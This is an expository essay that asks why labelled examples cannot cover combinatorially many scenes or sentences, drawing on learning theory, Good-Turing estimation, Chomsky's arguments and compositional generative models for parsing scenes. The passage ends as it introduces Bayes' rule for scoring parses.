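# Generalising to new situations from limited experience: why labelled examples cannot cover the space, and what compositional models would need

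## How the number of possible situations outruns any labelled dataset

Generalisation, in machine learning and in the study of the mind, is the ability to respond correctly to cases outside one's past experience. A child who has only met horses in fields will recognise a horse on a beach. A program that sorts photographs needs the same ability, because almost none of the photographs it receives will match one from its training. Part of the difficulty is that situations consist of parts, which combine in so many ways that nobody could collect and label an example of each combination. Linguists make a similar observation about sentences, most of which are new to whoever hears them. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want machines that hold a model of how scenes arise and run it backwards, others want machines that combine symbols by rule, and others expect neural networks, programs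 whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, to generalise once their training data are broad enough.

### Learning from labelled examples

The argument mostly concerns supervised learning, in which people give a program labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the correct answers. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate it with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images, each in one of ten classes such as frogs, ships or trucks. A learning algorithm takes in some of these labelled images and returns a classifier, which is a function from every possible image to one of the ten labels. They also give an everyday example, in which a shopper at the Groningen market has eaten some mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness which of the mangoes on display are good. If each feature runs from 0 to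 1, a mango is a point in a square, and a classifier is a region of the square marked "good".

With two features, dividing each side of the square into ten steps gives 100 cells, so a few hundred varied mangoes would leave few of them empty. Six features at ten steps each give a million cells, more than the shopper could ever sample. Each feature is a factor, meaning one respect in which situations vary, and each cell is a configuration, meaning a particular arrangement of parts, properties and relations. The number of configurations grows exponentially as factors are added, which is called combinatorial explosion.

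A learner needs something besides the examples to fill the empty cells. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove this by counting. If a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of those inputs, then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, those functions divide equally among the k possible outputs. In their worked example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner knows that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. These three observations fit 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion), and only a nineteenth of them send 0 to 0, the answer most people would give. One that doesn't is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which sends 0 to 9.

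Preferring the plain rule to the cubic is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour one generalisation over another when both fit the data. A bias can exclude functions in advance, as when the shopper considers only straight lines across her square, or rank them, as when she takes the simplest rule that fits. Past success cannot fully justify a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that carrying a lesson from old problems to a new one is itself a generalisation, so the same counting argument applies to it.

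The unseen cases that matter most for this subject are new combinations of familiar parts. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a penguin in the desert, shown to a system that has only seen penguins in the snow. They call a combination in-domain if it occurred in the training data, and out-of-domain if it did not but each of its parts appeared somewhere in that data. An animal that no training image contained is in neither group. With 20 animals and 20 backgrounds there are 400 pairings, and a photo collection that shows each animal only in its own habitat covers 20 of them. Handling the other 380 is compositional generalisation. Brady and colleagues note that the task has no solution without some restriction on how images arise, because two image-making processes can agree on every seen combination and differ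 on the unseen ones, and no amount of in-domain data will tell them apart.

### Thirteen parameters and 10³⁹ images

*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), an opinion piece about the use of many-layered neural networks in computer vision, illustrates how quickly the number of possible images grows. It describes a hypothetical graphics program that renders a single object using 13 parameters, including the camera's pose, the lighting and the object's texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can produce 1,000¹³, or 10³⁹, different images.

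Yuille and Liu estimate that a person sees roughly 10⁹ images a year, at 30 images a second, a figure that includes the hours of sleep. At that rate, it would take 10³⁰ years to look through the 10³⁹ possible images of one object. They also describe this total as "10³⁰ orders of magnitude larger" than any existing dataset, a slip for 10³⁰ times larger, which implies that the largest dataset at the time held about a billion images. Even a dataset of 10¹⁰ different images, all of this one object, would cover only one part in 10²⁹ of the possibilities.

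One objection is that 1,000 values per parameter is far too many, since nobody needs a new label when a lamp moves by a thousandth of its range. If only ten values of each parameter differ noticeably, the total drops to 10¹³, and the same 10¹⁰ images cover 0.1% of it. With three values per parameter, the total is about 1.6 million, and the dataset could hold every configuration thousands of times over. The headline figure therefore depends on a number that Yuille and Liu stipulate, and the problem disappears if a reader chooses a small enough number instead.

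Even with only three values per factor, the number of possible scenes grows from about 1.6 million with thirteen factors to 2 × 10¹⁴ with thirty. A camera in a street or a kitchen rarely sees a lone object against one of a few backgrounds, and every further object adds its own position, pose and texture. Occlusion, where one thing hides part of another, adds more variation. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates that an object with P parts and N possible occluders can be hidden in roughly P to the power N ways. The paper's car images have 39 labelled parts, so three occluders would give about 59,000 patterns and six would give 3.5 billion. Real occluders tend to hide neighbouring parts together, which reduces these figures, but each extra occluder still multiplies the count.

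### The same-distribution assumption, and rare cases

A statistician might not worry that a dataset covers only a small fraction of possible situations, because a random sample of a thousand voters represents a large country about as well as a small one.

Standard learning theory rests on the same idea. It assumes that the training cases and all later cases are independent draws from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. Under this assumption, a classifier has a true risk, the probability that it mislabels a new case. For a classifier fixed beforehand, the possible gap between its true risk and its error rate on a sample depends on the number of test cases and hardly at all on the number of possible cases. Ten thousand random test images are usually enough to estimate the true risk to within a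 percentage point, whether they come from a population of a million or of 10³⁹. When training selects the classifier from a class of functions, that class must also have finite capacity, which is roughly a limit on how flexibly it can fit any sample. A large enough sample then keeps the observed error close to the true risk for every function in the class at once.

Yuille and Liu write in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter version of their paper for the online magazine The Gradient, that finite random samples will never be large enough to represent a combinatorial world. That claim is therefore too sweeping, since finite samples can be large enough for average performance.

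An average error rate weights each mistake by how often it occurs, so it barely reflects mistakes that are rare but serious. Yuille and Liu give the example of a baby sitting in the road, which almost never appears in the datasets used to train autonomous vehicles. Suppose that one road scene in 100,000 contains a baby and that a detector misses every one. These misses add only 0.001 percentage points to its error rate. A test on 10,000 random scenes would include no such scene about nine times in ten, so the tester would most likely pass the detector without discovering the fault.

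The assumption can also be false. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines distribution shift as the situation where the data a system meets in operation come from a different distribution than its training data. This happens, for example, when a car that learned to drive in California drives in a Norwegian winter. The guarantee about average error then no longer applies, however many scenes the car was trained on.

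### Estimating how much is unseen

How likely is it that the next case belongs to a type with no example at all in the data? Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts, and biologists now estimate the same quantity to decide how many more genomes to sequence. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain the method with an urn of coloured balls. Draw n balls, putting each one back, and count the colours that turned up exactly once. Then:

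chance that the next colour is new ≈ (number of colours seen exactly once) ÷ n

If we take one ball at random out of a sample of n, its colour is absent from the other n − 1 balls exactly when that colour was seen only once. The share of such balls in the sample therefore estimates how often a ball has a colour not found among n − 1 others. For large n, this is close to the chance that the next ball drawn has a colour not found among all n, and the bias is at most 2/(n + 1).

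Suppose a company has recorded 1,000,000 road scenes and sorted them into types by content and layout, and 300,000 of the types have occurred only once. The Good-Turing method estimates a 30% chance (300,000 ÷ 1,000,000) that the next scene will be of a type for which the company has no example. Sampling error has little effect on this figure. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the estimate between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, and for a million scenes the square root of that is about 0.08 percentage points.

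The formula does not include the total number of possible types. Lee and Böhme show that the expected unseen share depends almost entirely on the counts in the sample, and that the influence of everything else shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. A count as large as 10³⁹ therefore does not by itself show that a dataset will miss most real cases. A memoriser can handle an immense space if nearly all real cases fall in a small, well-covered part of it, but it will fail in a far smaller space if the cases are spread evenly. If the 10¹³ coarse images of the previous calculation were all equally common, a sample of a million would have only about a one in twenty chance of containing any repeat. Practically every image in it would be the only one of its type, so the estimated unseen share would be near 100%.

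The estimate assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It also depends on how types are defined, since sorting cases more finely produces more types seen only once. The system has to generalise on the 30% of cases that belong to new types, but it may generalise well, so the 30% is not an error rate.

### Failures from the 2010s

Yuille and Liu could cite networks that generalised badly. In *UnrealCV*, Qiu and Yuille (2016) built a tool for controlling the camera inside a video-game engine and used it to test an object detector, Faster-RCNN, on a sofa in a virtual living room. The detector had been trained on a standard photo collection, PASCAL (Yuille and Liu later gave it as ImageNet). The camera always pointed at the sofa while its angle changed and its distance varied between 200 and 290 centimetres. Qiu and Yuille scored the detector by average precision,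 a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the object without raising false alarms.

Human viewers found the sofa easily from every position, but the detector's precision ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. It averaged 0.84 over five directions around the sofa with the camera raised 30 degrees, and 0.29 with the camera raised 60 degrees. From one direction, it fell from 1.0 at the lower height to 0.1 at the higher. Qiu and Yuille guess that the training data favoured certain viewpoints. That would fit the pattern, since few people photograph a sofa from near the ceiling, but it is still a guess based on one sofa in one room.

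Wang and colleagues pasted a guitar over a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, and the network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. They write that the network had presumably seen people with musical instruments and birds in jungles, but never a monkey with a guitar. Pasting a motorbike over the monkey also made the network label it a human, and a bicycle produced both mistakes, with the handlebar labelled a bird. Yuille and Liu also describe early captioning programs trained on pictures in which giraffes always stood near trees. When shown a giraffe without trees, the programs left it out of the caption, even when it dominated the picture.

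All of these errors involve unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, and in the monkey and giraffe cases the label seems to depend on which objects usually appear together. These examples are poor evidence about the systems of 2026, because the networks dated from the mid-2010s and learned from collections far smaller than today's. A few doctored pictures can also show that a kind of error happens, but hardly how often.

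### Narrow domains, and the problem of testing

Yuille and Liu make an exception for medical images, where they expect deep nets to be extremely successful because the context varies comparatively little. The pancreas, for example, is always very close to the duodenum. In these images, the factors described above are so closely linked that most combinations never occur, and a dataset of ordinary size can cover those that do. But unusual tumours are still rare even where the anatomy varies little, so such a dataset may still miss them. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yuille and Liu list a missed cancerous tumour among the rare errors with disastrous consequences.

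The number of possible images limits testing as well as training. Wang and colleagues write that we will "never have enough data both to train, and to test" opaque vision algorithms. Computer graphics can supply unlimited labelled images, but checking a detector on all 10¹³ coarse images of one object, at a thousand a second, would still take more than 300 years.

Yuille and Liu propose testing algorithms on worst cases instead of relying on average performance. This works when people already know what causes errors. Stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras, has trouble with shiny surfaces and surfaces that lack texture, so researchers can render scenes that vary each hazard and record where an algorithm fails. Testing every combination of three hazards at ten levels each takes a thousand tests, which a computer can run in an afternoon. But Yuille and Liu concede that for most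 visual tasks, nobody can draw up such a short list of hazards. For these tasks, they suggest broadening the adversarial attack, a deliberate search for inputs that cause errors. The search could also hide objects behind others or change their physical properties, as long as a human viewer could still cope. Such a search can expose faults, but it can't show that there are none.

### What the count leaves open

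The counting argument is decisive against a learner that stores its examples and answers only when a new case matches one of them. Yuille and Liu also use it to argue that deep nets "in their current forms" are highly unlikely to be able to deal with the explosion in possible images, but this follows only if deep nets are not very different from that learner. They describe a deep net as something like a dictionary of image templates, good at filling in between the patterns it has seen and unable to go much beyond them. They present this as a rough picture of how networks work, and the number of possible images, however large, cannot establish that it is right.

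Thirteen parameters with 1,000 values each can generate 10³⁹ different images. There are only 13,000 parameter values in all, so a learner that discovered what each parameter does on its own would not need to see the combinations. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, consider a much larger space, the 256 to the power of a million possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each picture, yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can perform the task. Lin and colleagues argue that this is because the laws of physics confine real images to an exponentially tiny fraction of the possible ones, and this fraction closely resembles the one on which networks work well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free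 Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly argue that real problems disproportionately produce data with short descriptions, and that neural networks are also biased towards such data.

None of this proves that networks generalise to penguins in deserts. Lin and colleagues analyse how large a network must be to represent a useful function, not how many examples it needs to learn one. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, a 2025 discussion of their argument, accepts that useful functions are a minute fraction of all functions and treats how networks find them as the interesting question. The number of configurations rules out memorising them, but it does not rule out generalisation by a learner that exploits the structure of scenes. Whether a given learner can pick up that structure from a small fraction of the combinations must be determined in other ways.

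## Chomsky's point about novel sentences and how far it carries over

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) pointed out that a speaker with only "a finite and accidental experience with language" can still produce or understand an indefinite number of new sentences. A list of the sentences heard so far could not explain this ability. Chomsky instead proposed a grammar, by which he meant a finite device that generates every grammatical sentence of a language and no ungrammatical ones.

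His best-known example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which he set beside the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, and he assumed that nobody had ever uttered either one, or even any part of them. Yet English speakers read the first with normal sentence intonation and remember it easily, while they read the second like a list of unrelated words. In a plainer example, a speaker may never have met "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but knows at once that only "whale" can go there. "A fragile whale" is an out-of-domain combination, like the penguin in the desert.

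The 1957 book treats a grammar as the linguist's theory of a language. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) adds that every speaker has internalised a grammar, mostly without being aware of its rules. Between the two books, Chomsky wrote *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), which criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain speech by conditioning. Chomsky objected that we constantly read and hear new sequences of words, recognise them as sentences and understand them. *Aspects* lists the explanations he thought this ruled out: physical similarity to old sentences, shared frames or word classes, conditioning, and any kind of "generalization" known to psychology or philosophy.

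The slogan that a language "makes infinite use of finite means" comes from the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, whose introduction to general linguistics appeared in 1836. Chomsky credits him with the idea but says Humboldt lacked the technical tools to spell it out. Twentieth-century work on the foundations of mathematics provided those tools by showing how a rule can apply to its own output.

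### A small grammar, its sentences and one parse

*Syntactic Structures* contains a grammar small enough that its sentences can be counted by hand. In the rules, the arrow means "rewrite as", NP stands for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, T for the article and N for noun.

- Sentence → NP + VP
- NP → T + N
- VP → Verb + NP
- T → the
- N → man, ball
- Verb → hit, took

Chomsky's grammar generates a sentence by starting with the symbol Sentence and rewriting it until only words remain. Sentence becomes NP + VP, then T + N + VP, and eventually "the man hit the ball". His word lists end in "etc.", but the two nouns and two verbs he names give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences, including "the ball took the man". Ten nouns and ten verbs would give 1,000.

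One more rule, adapted from a remark of Chomsky's about prepositional phrases, removes the limit:

- NP → T + N + Prep + NP

A noun phrase can now contain another noun phrase, which can contain a third, and so on, so there is no longest sentence. With ten prepositions such as "near" and "behind", the vocabulary is 31 words, and the grammar generates 60 trillion sentences of exactly twenty words. Each has seven nouns, seven occurrences of "the", five prepositions and a verb. The total is the number of ways to choose the words, 10⁷ × 10⁵ × 10, multiplied by the six places where the verb can stand.

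Multiplying word choices can overstate the number of possible sentences. The linguistics blog Language Log criticises a calculation that multiplied the sizes of three ten-word lists to get 1,000 things a person could say, because many of the resulting strings are ungrammatical. The figure of 60 trillion includes only grammatical strings, because the rules allow no others, though most of them describe absurd events.

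Suppose someone who has these rules hears "the man near the piano took the ball" for the first time. Looking up the words gives the sequence T, N, Prep, T, N, Verb, T, N. "The piano" and "the ball" both match T + N, so they are noun phrases. "The man" matches too, but a parser that stops there has "near the piano" left over and must back up. The new rule then joins "the man near" and "the piano" into one long noun phrase. "Took the ball" is a verb phrase, and the two phrases together make a Sentence.

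The parse determines who took the ball. Although "piano" comes directly before "took", and "the piano took the ball" is itself a sentence of this grammar, those words do not form a unit here. A listener who knows only the words and the rules can understand the sentence without having heard it before.

A generative grammar assigns a structure to each sentence but does not specify how anyone finds that structure. Chomsky is explicit that it is not a model of a speaker or a hearer.

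### Miller's count, and whether infinity matters

The best-known figure for English as a whole, usually credited to the psychologist George Miller, is 10²⁰ sentences of up to twenty words. It comes from assuming that a speaker has, on average, ten words to choose from at each of twenty positions. The website The Language Nerds calculates that memorising all these sentences, at five seconds each, would take about a hundred trillion years. The correct total is 5 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 16 trillion years, which is still more than a thousand times the age of the universe. *Richard Lederer marvels at our capacity to invent language* gives a similar figure of ten trillion years for saying every twenty-word sentence aloud.

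The ten choices are an assumption, much like the 1,000 values per parameter in Yuille and Liu's count of images. With five choices at each position, memorising the sentences would take 15 million years. With three, there would be 3.5 billion sentences, which would take 550 years, and with two, it would take two months. So the conclusion holds only if there are, on average, roughly three or more choices at each position.

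Lederer also reports a count that relies less on guesswork. A professor named Ohmann took 25 people's sentences about a single situation, involving an agitated tourist and a bear in a telephone booth, and used a computer to calculate how many grammatical sentences could be made from the material in them. The result was 19.8 billion sentences about the same event, which would take some 3,100 years to get through at five seconds each.

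All these totals are finite, whereas linguists often say that a language has infinitely many sentences. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz have questioned the appeal to infinity. Chomsky wrote in 1957 that linguists assume infinity because it simplifies the description of a language. He granted that a fixed limit on how many times any rule may apply would make English finite, and a list of its sentences possible in principle, but the resulting grammar would be too complicated to be of much use.

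Real listeners cannot follow sentences of unlimited complexity. "The cat that the dog that the girl owns chased ran away" follows the rules of English, but Chomsky ranks sentences of this kind low in acceptability and attributes this to limited memory. In their encyclopedia article *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts (2024) set aside the question of infinity because people can already use far too many expressions to memorise. That seems right, and it makes the comparison with images easier, because nobody has to show that the number of possible scenes is infinite.

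### Productivity, systematicity and the poverty of the stimulus

Discussions of Chomsky's argument often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The counts above support only the claim about productivity, the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of new expressions.

Systematicity means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand related ones. In Nefdt and Potts's example, whoever understands "the kitten sleeps", and knows how kittens and puppies are related, also understands "the puppy sleeps". A system can be systematic without being productive. Anyone who can parse "the man hit the ball" with the eight-sentence grammar can also parse "the ball hit the man", but the grammar generates only eight sentences. Conversely, *Syntactic Structures* describes a device that is productive, generating "the old man comes",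 "the old old man comes" and so on without limit, but can do little except repeat "old". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later based much of their case for symbolic thought on systematicity.

The poverty of the stimulus is the claim that what a child hears is too little to determine the grammar she learns. Chomsky argues for it on the grounds that the speech children hear is limited and of poor quality, yet they acquire strikingly uniform grammars, whatever their intelligence or motivation. He infers that children must start with much of the general form of a grammar already in place. He finds a version of this idea in Humboldt, who thought that nobody can really teach a language, only provide the conditions in which it develops.

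In *The Generative enterprise is alive*, Fong (2024) discusses two of Chomsky's sentences that illustrate the problem. "Eagles that fly are swimming" becomes the question "Are eagles that fly swimming?" A child might conclude that questions move the first "are" to the front, or that they move the "are" of the main clause. Both rules fit this sentence, but they give different results for "eagles that are swimming fly". Moving the first "are" there produces the ungrammatical "are eagles that swimming fly?" A child who has heard only the simpler kind of question has evidence for both rules, so if she never makes the mistake, something other than that evidence must have favoured the right one.

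This is the same difficulty as in Ebtekar and colleagues' example, where many rules fit the same data. Productivity corresponds instead to the number of configurations, which are too many to list. A program given the rules above is fully productive without having to learn anything. So the number of possible sentences is not evidence that grammar is innate, nor is the number of possible images evidence that knowledge of scenes is innate.

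### Word statistics and new sentences

Chomsky's argument from new sentences to grammars also depended on rejecting statistical models. *Syntactic Structures* claims that any statistical model of grammaticalness must rule out "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal for the same reason, that neither has occurred. That is true of a model that counts word sequences and gives zero probability to any missing from its data. But engineers smooth such models, which means they reserve some probability for unseen sequences.

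The crudest kind of smoothing adds one to every count, which gives the two sentences about the same tiny probability and so bears Chomsky out. A model that sorts words into classes can do better. It asks how often one class follows another, then how often each word occurs within its class. The two sentences contain the same five words, so the word probabilities cancel and only the order of the classes matters. Suppose, with invented but reasonable figures, that a noun follows an adjective 70% of the time, a verb follows a noun 30% of the time, and an adjective follows a noun only 1% of the time. Filling in the other steps in the same spirit, including the start and end of the sentence, gives:

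Original: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4.2 × 10⁻⁵

Reversed: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The original is 840 times more probable under the model, although none of its word pairs appeared in the training data. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried a statistical model on Chomsky's actual pair of sentences and also found the grammatical one far more probable. Statistical models can also handle an unlimited number of sentences. *Finitary models*, from the early 1960s, grants that a stochastic theory "readily accommodates an infinitude of alternative sentences". Linzen notes in a set of lecture slides, *Successes and Failures of Compositionally in Neural Networks for Language*, that even smoothed n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, "do more than memorize". People's ability to understand new sentences therefore shows that they know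 more than a list of sentences, but it does not show that they have a grammar.

Chomsky's better argument concerns words that depend on each other at a distance. In "the man who said that it rained is arriving today", the word "man" requires "is" and excludes "are". Any declarative sentence can replace "it rained", including a long one with dependencies of its own. A model that uses only the last five words cannot connect "man" to "is" when "man" comes earlier than that, and a model with a wider window fails in the same way on longer sentences. In a footnote, he made the same objection to word-class models, using strings of the form "the man who … are here", which can look correct at both ends and still be ungrammatical.

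He used examples like these to sketch a proof that no machine with a fixed number of internal states, producing one word at each step, can generate all and only the sentences of English. The proof assumes that sentences can be nested inside one another without limit, so anyone who doubts that English is infinite can doubt the proof. The objection to short windows doesn't depend on that assumption, because even in ordinary sentences, related words can be too far apart to fit in the window.

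Neural networks can use context from beyond a window of five words. Linzen's slides describe a test in which a network had to choose between "sleep" and "sleeps" in "The colorless green ideas that sit by the honor sleep/sleeps furiously". The meaning doesn't help, and "honor", a singular noun, stands between the subject and its verb. The network was an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries information forward, and its designers had not built in any phrase structure. On both ordinary and nonsense sentences, all the accuracies reported for people and the network were between 70% and 98%, where guessing would give 50%. The network must have learned something more general than word pairs, but we can't tell from these scores whether it resembles Chomsky's rules.

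### The dispute over language models

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models, the networks behind programs such as ChatGPT, undermine Chomsky's whole approach. Fong quotes him as saying that these models "discover structure – including hierarchical structure – from their training" and that they are precise enough to run on a computer, "unlike most parts of generative linguistics". If he is right, a finite system can handle new sentences without hand-written rules or a built-in grammar.

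Fong disputes some of the facts. He points out that linguists have built substantial working implementations of several theories of syntax, including Chomsky's. He also tried ChatGPT on "the mechanic who fixed the car carefully packed his tools", where "carefully" can modify either verb. One of its answers was fine, and another fell short of what a person would say, even after a hint. Given "are eagles that swimming fly?", it answered a grammatical version of the question instead of objecting to the grammar. Fong used a handful of prompts on a program from 2023, so his results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

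Chomsky's other objection would hold even if a language model never made a mistake. Generative linguistics aims to explain why human languages have the form they do, and how a child acquires one from little exposure with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. A network trained on vast amounts of text does not explain either. This is a fair reply to someone who offers language models as a theory of the human mind, but not to someone who only wants a machine that understands new sentences.

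Fong also repeats the argument from novelty, saying that even GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion parameters could not hold an infinite number of sentences. That is true, but it counts only against a network that memorises. A trained network is a finite system that accepts any number of new inputs, so both sides can agree with Chomsky that a list of sentences is not enough. They disagree about what the finite system is like and where it comes from.

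*Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* (Bever, Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) responds to an article by Bowers and colleagues about neural networks as models of human vision. It accepts the networks as engineering achievements but rejects them as models of the mind. One of its arguments concerns inductive bias. Quoting Bowers and colleagues, it says that networks readily learn number agreement in invented languages whose structures occur in no human language. People can learn such rules too, but apparently in a different way. In a brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, learning a real foreign language activated Broca's area, which is involved in language, while learning a rule impossible in human language activated only areas for general problem-solving.

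If networks really do learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease, their bias differs from that of humans. They may then need far more text than a child does, but they won't necessarily fail on new sentences of English. To succeed, they only need a bias towards the right generalisations about English, whatever its source.

### From sentences to scenes

The argument that there are too many sentences to store as a list applies equally to scenes. It is less clear that a scene has anything like a grammar. Bever and colleagues themselves contrast the two domains, saying that vision mostly organises an independent physical world, while the human mind creates language almost entirely. A listener can rely on the speaker having used much the same grammar to build the sentence, whereas physics, builders and traffic produce a street without arranging it for a viewer to parse.

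Sentences also consist of discrete units. *Syntactic Structures* defines a sentence as a finite sequence of elements from a finite set, such as letters or phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). There is no word halfway between "hit" and "hat". But a chair can stand at any angle, so the number of chair scenes depends on how finely we divide the angles, as it did for Yuille and Liu's rendered object.

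Continuity can make learning easier as well. A chair turned by 31 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 30, so a few examples may cover all the angles between them, whereas a listener who knows "man" and "ball" has learned nothing about "piano". Much of the image count comes from such small differences, which have no counterpart in Miller's count and may cause a learner little trouble. A new sentence is more like a new combination of objects, surroundings and relations. There are fewer such combinations than images, but their number still grows exponentially.

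Words also come in a known order, which objects in a room lack. The parser of "the man near the piano took the ball" only had to group neighbouring words, and a row of eight words has 28 unbroken stretches of two or more. With eight objects in a room, there are 247 possible groups of two or more. Nearness in the image reduces the number of groups to consider, but it can mislead, because a lamp that appears to touch a person's head may be standing several metres behind it.

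Objects also hide one another, whereas every word of a clearly spoken sentence reaches the listener. A car behind a bus may show no wheels, and whoever parses the scene has to infer them. Language has a milder form of this problem. In Bever and colleagues' example "the chicken is ready to eat", the listener must work out whether the chicken will eat or be eaten. But the grammar allows only those two readings, while any object smaller than the bus could be hidden behind it.

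The parse above began by looking up each word in a list, and scenes come with no such list. A bicycle might count as one part, or as a frame, two wheels and a handlebar, and the better choice depends on whether the viewer wants to avoid it or repair it. The contrast between sentences and scenes is weaker for a child learning to speak, who has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound and discover categories such as noun phrase, which never appear in the sentence itself. Still, the people around her already share a vocabulary, and she hears them use the same words repeatedly. A system that learns from images has to find parts that will be useful in new arrangements, without speakers who have already agreed on them.

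Finally, grammars exclude a great deal. Chomsky could test a proposed grammar against strings that every speaker rejects, but few arrangements of objects are impossible. A cup hanging in mid-air is impossible, but a penguin in the desert is merely unusual. A scene parser therefore has fewer signs that it has made a mistake. When the sentence parser had "near the piano" left over, this showed that "the man" could not be the whole subject. An unexplained patch in an image might also mean that the parser has divided the scene wrongly, but it might be an object that is new to the parser.

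## The case for parsing scenes with a compositional generative model

To decide whether an unexplained patch in an image is a new object or a sign of a wrong parse, it helps to know what each possible arrangement of objects would look like. A generative model can provide this because it describes how hidden causes, such as objects, their positions and the lighting, produce an image. A computer can run the model forwards to make new images. Supporters of this approach also want to run it backwards, by searching for the causes that would have produced a given image. They argue that a model that builds scenes from reusable parts can interpret combinations that never occurred in its training data.

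The idea dates back at least to the 1860s, when the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which we see whatever objects would normally have caused the impressions on our eyes. Twentieth-century researchers suggested that listeners recognise words in a similar way, partly by generating candidates in their heads and comparing them with the sound. This is usually called analysis by synthesis. The mathematicians Ulf Grenander and David Mumford later developed related methods for images.

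In *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille explain why seeing might require inference. Objects sit among clutter and hide one another, and projection onto a flat image discards depth, so the visible features of any one object are highly variable and ambiguous. A small cup close to the camera can have the same outline as a large cup farther away.

*Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* (Williams, 2023) describes a recent version of the programme. From one or more photographs, a computer would reconstruct a three-dimensional scene of objects, each with a type, shape, appearance and pose, along with the lighting and camera settings. "Stuff" such as grass and sky has no definite shape, so it needs different models from "things" such as chairs. The computer would also need a model of which objects tend to occur together and how they relate.

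Yuille and Liu expect this approach to cope with the combinatorial explosion because a learner can use a finite amount of data to acquire parts and rules that cover exponentially many combinations. In their analogy, Ptolemy's model of the solar system gave very accurate predictions, but astronomers needed a great deal of data to fix the details of its epicycles. Newton's laws have very few free parameters and explain why the planets move as they do.

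### What a parser needs

Yuille and Liu illustrate the approach with invented worlds of letters, where bars, fragments and other letters can hide much of what is there. An even simpler world, with only capital Es and Fs and loose bars and strokes, is enough to show what a parser needs and how it fails when one of those things is missing.

The program first needs a vocabulary of reusable parts, which in this world are upright and horizontal strokes. Without one, every new arrangement is a single unfamiliar pattern, and the program can only look for a stored image that resembles it. The program must also treat a stroke as the same part wherever it occurs. If the middle strokes of an E and an F were unrelated entries, nothing learned about one would help with the other.

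Rules of combination specify how parts form larger units. An E is an upright with three horizontal strokes attached on its right, and an F lacks the lowest of them. A program that had the strokes but not the rules could find seven strokes in an image but could not tell that they form an E and an F side by side. *Scene Grammars, Factor Graphs, and Belief Propagation* (2016) applies the same idea to scenes. Its rules specify which small groups of objects typically occur together and how they relate, for example that one is part of another or aligned with it. One of its grammars describes faces and their parts, in varying numbers and many possible positions.

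The parser must also bind properties to the right objects. A red E beside a blue F contains the same letters and colours as a blue E beside a red F, so a list of them could not distinguish the two scenes. One solution is to give each object its own slot, the part of the hidden description that holds its type, colour and position together. Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, mention a related weakness in the image generators of 2022, which could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square but had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

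A decoder is the function that turns a hidden description into the image it predicts. In the letter world, it has to draw strokes in the right places and nearer objects over farther ones. Without it, the program could not check whether the proposed letters account for all the ink or imply ink that isn't there. The alternative is an encoder, which goes directly from the image to a description. Brady and colleagues argue from a proof that the necessary inductive bias is much harder to build into an encoder than into a decoder.

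Even with a perfect decoder, some parses fit an image equally well. An F with a loose stroke lying exactly at its foot produces the same image as an E. People would see an E, because a loose stroke is so unlikely to lie exactly there. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs a prior over arrangements, which gives the probability of each arrangement before the program takes the image into account.

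Finally, a parser needs a way to narrow the search for a good parse. Without one, it would be useless in practice, even if it were correct in principle. Twenty strokes can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways, and that is before the program considers which letter each group might be. Checking all of these groupings at a million a second would take more than a year and a half.

### Scoring and revising a parse

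Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the prior with the decoder's predictions to score each parse:

P(parse | image) = P(image | parse) × P(parse) ÷ P(image)

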